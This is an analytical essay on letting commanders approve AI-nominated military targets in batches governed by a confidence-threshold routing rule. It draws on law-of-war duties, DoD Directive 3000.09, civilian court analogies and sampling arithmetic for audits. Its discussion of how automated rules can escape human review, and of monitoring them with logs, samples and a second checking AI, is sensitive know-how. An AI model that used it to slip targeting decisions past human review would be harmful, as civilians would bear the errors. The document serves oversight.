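Armed forces have always made some of these choices in advance. Sari describes how the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves the sets of targets that planners may develop. Its members can decide that bridges are possible targets without seeing any particular bridge. NATO doctrine also sets standards in advance for how accurate and timely the information from detection systems must be.

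This precedent shows that general criteria are a normal part of targeting. It also gives some support to the argument about the routing rule, because NATO considers the choice of target sets important enough for its highest political body. A confidence threshold could affect as many targets as that choice, so there seems to be little reason to treat it as just a software setting.

Rules of engagement also usually leave a person to apply them to each strike. In 2003, Rumsfeld reviewed strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians, but commanders still had to approve the strikes below that number. A batch scheme removes individual judgment below the threshold, which is a larger change than moving that judgment from one officer to another.

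Automatic air defence is a closer precedent. After a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew, the board of inquiry treated the system's broad criteria as a choice that people could have made better.

Another reply is that the commander signs the rule and answers for it. This works well if the same commander signs both the rule and the batch, but in a long campaign different people may sign them. Suppose a general approves the criteria in January, and in March a colonel signs a batch that includes a wrongly identified house. Neither officer has looked at the house. The general can truthfully say that the colonel approved the strike, and the colonel can truthfully say that the nomination met the general's criteria.

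In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would settle whether a general or a colonel is accountable for a given strike. But they also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, which would rule out batch approval.

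The memo also points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. It probably would not cover a routing rule inside such a system either. Other US procedures might still require a review of the rule, but the directive, which is the best-known policy on military autonomy, does not guarantee one.

### Judgment built in at the design stage

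A supporter of batch approval could accept that the routing rule is a targeting decision and see that as an advantage. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, provides the reasoning in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, although he does not discuss batch approval. He argues that in combat a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because people at that point are short of time and information and differ from one another.

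In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans in the area are harmless. Soldiers have to rely on clues such as a van's movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. He reasons that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is acting on intuition affected by stress and fatigue.

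Any method will miss some dangerous vans and wrongly flag some harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass in a month and five carry explosives. A strict setting flags four of the five, plus 20 harmless vans, while a looser one flags all five, plus 100 harmless vans. Choosing the looser setting means accepting 80 more false alarms to catch one more bomb. That may be reasonable if flagged vans are briefly searched, but it would be indefensible if they are hit by air strikes. Two tired soldiers at different checkpoints might also make this trade-off differently. Santoro wants commanders and designers to decide it beforehand, in line with doctrine, law and political accountability.

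Santoro anticipates the objection that war is too unpredictable for this. He asks why one person under extreme pressure should do better in a situation so new that a model trained on extensive data cannot handle it. That is a fair challenge for a soldier with seconds to act, but less convincing where somebody could look for more information. His criticism concerns an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and a good review would supply more, as a recent image of the Minab school could have done.

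Consistency is also valuable only if the balance is right. A badly set rule repeats the same mistake every time, whereas inconsistent reviewers may catch some of the errors. The essay contains reasoning but no measurements, so the Swedish screening trial is better evidence that designers can sort cases well, though every scan in that trial still had a human reader.

Santoro would keep people as monitors of the system as a whole, watching for signs that it is going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements. Monitors of a batch scheme might notice that the number of lorries approved as targets had doubled overnight. They would have more trouble noticing that a steady 3% of targets were wrong, because the pattern would not change.

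His position is therefore much closer to the argument about the routing rule than it first appears. He thinks the design stage is probably the most important point for human judgment, and he says trust requires "demonstrable evidence" that designers have made the right trade-offs. An unexamined default would not provide that evidence. He disagrees with critics of batch approval only about whether a well-examined rule can replace examining individual cases.

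### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the importance of early choices. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, uses "triage trap" for a process in which AI determines which options reach a commander, before the commander has compared any alternatives. Military doctrine covers who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but Talbert thinks it assumes that commanders can still see their options.

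He distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In a triage trap, competing explanations have already dropped out, so the software shows only one target and the commander can only approve that one. Training people to be more sceptical helps with automation bias, but it doesn't let them choose an option the software never shows.

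Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system moved that camera's feed down its list because it had stronger matches elsewhere. An analyst later found him by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. As Talbert says, one exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't prove how common it is.

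Triage that filters what the commander sees can hide a better target or a reason not to strike. The routing rule creates a different problem. Every target in a batch has already appeared as a nomination, and the commander can in principle open any folder, but has neither the time nor a reason to look. Batch approval can therefore let through a target that somebody should have rejected.

The difference could disappear in practice. Suppose the screen shows the commander only "700 low-risk nominations" and a button to approve them. The individual folders exist, but they play no part in the decision. Talbert also worries about options that are "present only nominally", which describes this screen well. A screen that listed each nomination's location, score and evidence would avoid this problem, at least if the commander had time to read it.

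A batch that lists every nomination can still leave out what else each object might be. A model that is 95% confident that an object is a rocket launcher may assign the remaining 5% to "lorry" or to "school bus". The threshold treats both cases the same, but a reviewer would want to know if the alternative was a school bus.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways support Talbert's general concern. They argue that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", so a person can formally authorise a strike after the system has framed the choice. Neither their memo nor Talbert's article measures how often this changes a decision.

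Talbert and Santoro differ less than their conclusions suggest. Talbert accepts that missile defence may need machine speed, and he values AI that brings the right evidence to a commander's attention. Santoro wants people to keep monitoring systems in use. They disagree mainly about individual decisions. Santoro doubts that people can reliably correct these decisions under pressure, while Talbert wants commanders to keep control of lethal decisions and to slow down for deliberate strikes. Talbert's argument is stronger when a strike is planned and the target is fixed, because a reviewer with more time can get new evidence. When a launcher is about to fire, waiting may bring little evidence and do real harm, so Santoro's case for settling the criteria beforehand is stronger.

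### Who "plans or decides upon" an attack

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In a batch scheme, that could mean the officer who signs the batch, the one who sets the routing rule or even the engineer who chose a default.

States disagreed about the phrase when they negotiated the Protocol. According to Sari, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Switzerland recorded a reservation to that effect when it ratified the Protocol in 1982 and withdrew it in 2005. Under the British manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Sari considers this broader view both better and now dominant. The test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out.

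On the Swiss and Austrian view, the duty in a batch scheme might fall on the general who wrote the routing rule but not on the junior officer who signed the batch. On the British view, the duty clearly covers the junior officer, because he can remove a target or refuse to sign.

The general who wrote the rule is probably covered on the British view too. Sari classes setting selection standards and engagement criteria as "second-order acts", which are choices about how other people or machines will later identify and select targets. In his analysis of autonomous weapons, people do part of the verification in advance when they define the target class and set how certain a match must be. By analogy, an officer who sets a confidence threshold for a particular campaign is helping to plan its attacks. An officer who changes the threshold for nominations already in the queue is even more closely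 connected to those attacks.

Sari also cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from an attack in time and place, but says they must define the parameters a robot follows and make sure it has the information to apply them. For a routing rule, this would mean that the officer who writes "no protected site within 200 metres" must also have good reason to think the list of sites is complete and up to date.

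The vendor's engineer is harder to include. Someone who chose a default years earlier, for customers in several countries, had no particular attack in mind and no power over how a force would carry one out. Under the British test, that person probably neither plans nor decides on an attack. If the command never looked at the default, nobody who planned the attacks considered one of the main settings behind them. The command would still be responsible for its attacks. The June 2026 negotiating text on autonomous weapons, which does not cover decision-support systems, similarly says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

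Several states have said how they understand these duties. Australia's declaration, in the Dutch Treaty Database, refers to "military commanders and others responsible for planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks". The word "others" could include a staff officer who sets criteria. The declaration adds that these people necessarily decide on the basis of their assessment of information from all sources. The United Kingdom made a similar statement when it ratified the Protocol. Such statements protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, but they assume that somebody has assessed the information. A commander who signs 700 unopened folders would have to argue that measured error rates, together with the software's analysis, amounted to an assessment. That argument could be reasonable for parked artillery, but much less so for houses.

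Article 57(2)(b) creates a separate duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive. In its statement on ratification, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, Britain said it understood this duty to cover only people with the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack. A duty commander or a pilot would usually qualify, while an officer who wrote the routing rule months earlier might not. The duty gives people near a batched target limited protection, because an error is unlikely to become apparent if nobody looks at the nomination.

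No court appears to have ruled on whether setting a routing rule counts as planning an attack. The broader reading of Article 57 supports counting it as planning when an officer sets the rule for actual operations. But setting the rule cannot complete the verification, which must still cover each target.

### Credit scores, fraud reports and visas

Civilian courts and officials have faced a similar question about scores that influence decisions without formally making them. The closest ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, considered credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the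 automatic refusal of an online loan application.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

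The German court that referred the case saw a gap. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The general who signed the rule and the colonel who signed the batch could leave a similar gap, as could a command that did not understand its vendor's threshold.

The EU court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing the law. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026)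 calls this a broad interpretation of what counts as a decision.

The same reasoning would give a practical test for batch approval. If commanders signed nearly every batch unchanged, the rule would in effect have decided which nominations they approved. It would be only one influence on their decision if they examined the batches and regularly removed targets. The ruling is only an analogy, because the GDPR protects personal data and does not regulate attacks. A high approval rate could also reflect earlier filtering by the staff, as it could with Rumsfeld's fifty approvals.

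A less clear-cut Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud by sending risk reports about them. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found such a report had a significant effect on a person but no legal effect. The court did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but it did consider the report's effect when assessing whether the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. A court can therefore examine the consequences of a sorting system without first settling whether sorting is a decision.

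Britain's visa-streaming tool was closer in form to a routing rule. The Home Office used software to grade visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and officials gave the red ones more scrutiny. A person still decided every application, so the department could describe the tool as a way of allocating work. Campaigners brought a legal challenge, arguing that the tool discriminated by nationality. The Home Office did not accept the claims, but it stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled, and promised to redesign the process.

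Extra scrutiny under the visa tool could hurt an applicant by causing delay or making refusal more likely, whereas under a targeting rule it protects a family living near a nominated target. An applicant who suspected unfair treatment could also complain or go to court. A family whose house went into a batch would not know that the rule existed or that the house was one metre outside its limit.

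## Who sets, checks and changes the criteria

A family near a nominated target cannot challenge the routing rule, so only the force that uses the rule or the government above that force can check it. Current policy assigns some duties to everyone who can shape a routing rule, but no published policy appears to cover the rule itself.

### The people who can change the rule

| Who | How they affect the batch | Nearest published US requirement |
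|---|---|---|
| Commander | Opens target classes to batch approval and sets the limits | Use weapon systems only as senior officials approved them, and obey the law of war |
| Lawyer | Advises on whether the limits are lawful | Review a weapon system's legality when a service buys or modifies it |
| Intelligence staff | Record what each building is and when someone last checked | Compare target lists with the no-strike list |
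| Data engineer | Decides how the software treats blanks and conflicting records | Record models, versions and main datasets when AI helps to write or test software |
| Vendor | Chooses default thresholds and updates the model | Contract terms, which are largely unpublished |

The engineer's duty comes from a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must also approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. But the duty applies to code that AI helped to produce, so it would probably not require an engineer to record changing a value from 0.95 to 0.90 in a settings menu.

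The government has strong but imprecise leverage over vendors. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Even with this leverage, a command may not know which default thresholds came with the system it bought.

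According to the essay in War on the Rocks, UK targeting doctrine also involves a policy adviser, who considers whether a strike would be wise, while a legal adviser considers whether it would be lawful. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is quietly exploring a ceasefire. If software nominated him while he was alone on a desert road, he might meet none of the hybrid's triggers for individual review, though killing him could end the talks. A policy adviser would have to ask for such cases to be excluded before their own commander allowed batch approval for that class of target.

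### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support systems

The main US policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It seems to leave out decision-support systems because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It could cover a routing rule built into a weapon's own software, even if that rule used the same criteria as one in a decision-support system.

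Under the definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A closed batch, with a location for each target, could therefore qualify, though an open batch probably could not. If a commander approved "towed artillery in open country" and a weapon then found and attacked whatever matched, the weapon would count as autonomous.

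A US defense directive requires most lethal autonomous weapons to have approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar approval before use. The exceptions are mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. This is the closest US policy comes to a formal check on changed criteria. The directive doesn't define how large a change must be, so it is unclear whether lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 would require a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

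The text may already be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

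People outside the Pentagon want different things from the update. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rushed revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Just Security favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring routing rules under the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add rules for decision-support systems, including a mandatory legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare.

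Congress may put part of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment involves. A commander could argue that signing a well-tested routing rule would meet this requirement.

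Wider coverage would help only if officials followed the policy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, a command cannot know when a threshold has stopped working. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also reports that the office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The GAO's sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those projects were at an early stage.

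### Britain, Australia and the US civilian-harm policy

Britain's policy, Joint Service Publication 936, sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. Wider British policy calls for human involvement that suits the context. Both phrases could permit batch approval for guns in a desert and forbid it for houses, but someone would still have to define the boundary between those contexts.

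Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. Lawfulness includes the legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. According to an article in The Cove, neither the policy nor published targeting doctrine gives an operational standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation, and in practice Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into its software. An ally can therefore also set the rule for which targets are approved in batches and which go to a person one by one.

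The US civilian-harm instruction, CJCSI 5840.01, implements a broader Department of Defense policy, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023). That policy applies to military operations in which force can harm civilians, with exceptions such as detention. Its scope doesn't depend on whether a piece of software counts as a weapon, so a check on routing rules fits better under this policy than under Directive 3000.09.

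But carrying it out requires staff. In October 2024, CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in conflict, reported that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of its 166 civilian-harm posts and set up a steering committee, a policy directorate and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After Hegseth's cuts, Central Command's team had one person left. That person could read a routing rule before a commander signed it but could hardly follow its results through hundreds of strikes a day.

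### How criteria change in practice

A command can change a routing rule openly, as when a government issues a new casualty cut-off. The rule's effect can also change without anyone editing the rule. Suppose a vendor replaces a model with one that gives higher scores. The threshold stays at 0.95, but 60 nominations that the old model would have scored at 0.92 now score 0.96 and enter the batch.

Such a replacement can come suddenly. The Cove article gives the example of the US government's break with Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven. An executive order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, and the dispute was still in the courts in April. The article proposes a new legal review whenever a vendor updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system, though lawyers still debate whether Article 36 requires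 one.

Changes to software and to strike rules can also happen close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. Citing Manson's book, it dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017. The official who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

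President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year. Harm could have risen because commanders had more freedom to strike, because the software found more targets or because it found the wrong ones. The analysis is reasonable evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer in Somalia, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven. The US military still classifies how many strikes the software aided in Iraq and Syria. A command that changed its model and its routing rule in the same week would also have difficulty separating their effects in its own records.

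### Approval, logs and expiry dates

One possible check is to require approval of the batching rule from whoever could approve the worst strike it might let through. Suppose a captain may approve strikes with no expected civilian harm, and a general must approve any that could kill five civilians. Even a rule that admits only targets with an estimate of zero should then need the general's approval, because 20 of the 700 batched nominations in the invented example are wrong, and one of those could be a house with a family of five.

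Taken literally, this would send every rule to the president, since any misidentified building might be a hospital full of patients. The command has to choose a plausible worst case, preferably based on errors it has already found. Approving changes takes little of the general's time if the rule seldom changes. Delay is a bigger problem, because a duty officer who spots new decoys at three in the morning cannot wait for a signature. The command could let any officer tighten the rule at once but require the general's approval to loosen it.

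Logging a change to the criteria takes a few minutes. Each entry would record the old and new settings, the reason, the person responsible, the model version, the date of the database, and the number of waiting nominations that the change moved between batch and individual review. An officer who lowered the threshold to clear a queue would then have to record, for example, that 60 nominations had skipped individual review.

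According to War on the Rocks, such records matter after a mistake because there may be no analyst to ask about a strike approved in a batch. By contrast, investigators of a wrongful US strike in Kabul in 2021 could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. The log can help prevent a strike only if someone outside the shift reads it.

An expiry date makes the command look at the rule again, which might be after 30 days or as soon as the vendor changes the model. If nobody renews the rule, all 700 batched nominations return to individual review, which would take about 117 reviewer-hours a day. A commander facing that queue is likely to renew the rule without reading it. If the dates were staggered so that the rule for a quarter of the batch expired each week, a missed renewal would add about 29 hours a day, which staff could more easily absorb while they checked the criteria.

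A nomination with missing data should also go to a person. If 100 of the 700 lacked a population figure, reviewing them would take about 17 hours. An engineer can accidentally defeat this check by having the software fill blanks with zeros. An easy test is to delete fields from sample nominations and see whether the software escalates every one.

### Random samples from the batch

Moving some batched nominations to individual review at random would let a command measure the errors that its triggers miss. If a fraction p of a very large batch is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen nominations include no errors is

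(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, that chance falls below 5% when n reaches 299, which is where the earlier figure of about 300 error-free checks comes from.

A smaller sample is enough for a batch of 700 because the reviewers see a large part of the batch. If 1% of the nominations were wrong, there would be seven errors, and a random sample would need at least 243 nominations to have a less than 5% chance of missing them all.

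| Clean sample | Error rate it supports, at 95% confidence | Reviewer-hours, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 299 from a very large batch | Below 1% | 50 |
| 243 from a batch of 700 | Below 1% | 41 |
| 57 from a batch of 700 | Below 5% | 9.5 |

Checking 243 nominations a day would nearly double the 50 hours that staff already spend on the escalated group. If they spread the work over a week instead, checking about 290 of the 4,900 batched nominations would be enough. That is 42 a day, which takes seven hours. But the result would describe the week as a whole, and forces might have struck most of the targets before it was ready.

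Reviewers can usually detect a bad batch without checking every nomination. If 20 of 700 nominations are errors, a random sample of 97 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors they see, they need a sample of about 120 for the same chance of catching one. The commander should decide beforehand how many errors will stop the batch, because it would be tempting to explain away an awkward result. Reviewers should receive the sampled cases mixed with the escalated ones, without a "low-risk" label.

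An overall sample provides little information about a small group. If 70 of the 700 nominations came from one farming valley, about 24 of them would be in the sample of 243. Finding no errors among those 24 would support only the conclusion that the valley's error rate is below 10%. A command worried about the valley would have to sample it separately.

The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise a fraction d, a clean sample from a very large batch supports a weaker limit:

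limit on the true error rate = limit from the sample ÷ d

The 1% limit becomes 1.25% if reviewers catch 80% of errors, and 5% if they catch 20%. If they catch none, the sample cannot establish any limit.

Reviewers who use the same stale data as the routing rule can miss nearly all of the resulting errors. Suppose the batch contains 40 former barracks that now house families, as in the earlier example of a stale database. A reviewer who consults only that database will pass all 40, even when reviewing all 700 nominations, and the commander will receive a falsely reassuring report.

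Reviewers therefore need to check sampled cases against evidence that the rule did not use, such as a new image or a witness. If each check takes an hour, 57 cases would take 57 hours, compared with 41 hours for 243 quick reviews from the database. The smaller sample is still the better use of time because it can reveal changed buildings that the larger one would miss.

### Harm found after strikes

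The Cove article proposes that units keep a record of each AI-derived strike, with the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Comparing these records with what investigators find after strikes can expose an error that every record shared. If each record also identified the version of the routing rule, staff who learned that one house had been misidentified could find every other nomination that got through in the same way.

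Outside investigations require staff, access and time, and a military may not accept their findings. Shabibi describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. A command that counted only the harm it had officially accepted would record no error here and have no reason to change its criteria.

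### Talbert's guardrails

Talbert proposes three guardrails to protect human judgment from fast software. He would have different people find a target and authorise the attack, which takes more staff and adds delay. In small units, a short pause or a second check could replace the second person. He would also hide the confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgment, and make it as easy to question a target as to approve it. Before a strike, the decision-maker would have to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and approval would wait if they could not.

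These measures suit the escalated targets, which a person reviews one by one. They do little for the batch, where no analyst forms a first judgment and the commander would have to write a sentence for each of 700 targets. They would work better if applied to the routing rule, which decides which targets are escalated. Someone other than the officer who needs more targets would decide whether to loosen the threshold. A reviewer would estimate the batch's error rate before seeing the vendor's figure, and whoever chose 200 metres would record why they did not choose 250.

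Talbert concedes that people under pressure will find ways around such steps or treat them as a formality, and that some steps may be impractical when a defence has only seconds to react. It is easier to require written reasons for a rule, because staff can usually prepare the rule before the shooting starts.

### An AI that challenges recommendations

The essay in War on the Rocks proposes using a second AI as a "live red team" to continuously test targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This is attractive for a batch scheme because software could examine all 700 nominations and pass only the doubtful ones to people.

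The saving depends on how often the AI objects to correct nominations. Suppose it flags 16 of the 20 wrong nominations and 5% of the 680 correct ones. Reviewers would then get 50 extra cases, or a little over eight hours of work. If they caught 80% of the 16 flagged errors, about seven wrong nominations would remain in the batch instead of 20. If the AI flagged 20% of the correct nominations, the extra work would rise to about 25 hours and reviewers would catch no more errors. No published test reports either of the AI's flagging rates.

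The essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that people may defer to sophisticated software. It treats these as design problems and insists that investigators be able to audit the system. Shared data is a harder problem, because an AI that relied on the same stale database would also accept the 40 former barracks, and its agreement could make the commander more confident in those targets. The AI would need its own sources, and someone would have to set its threshold for raising an objection. Because the threshold would affect which nominations a person examines, it would need the same approval, log and expiry date as the rest of the routing rule.
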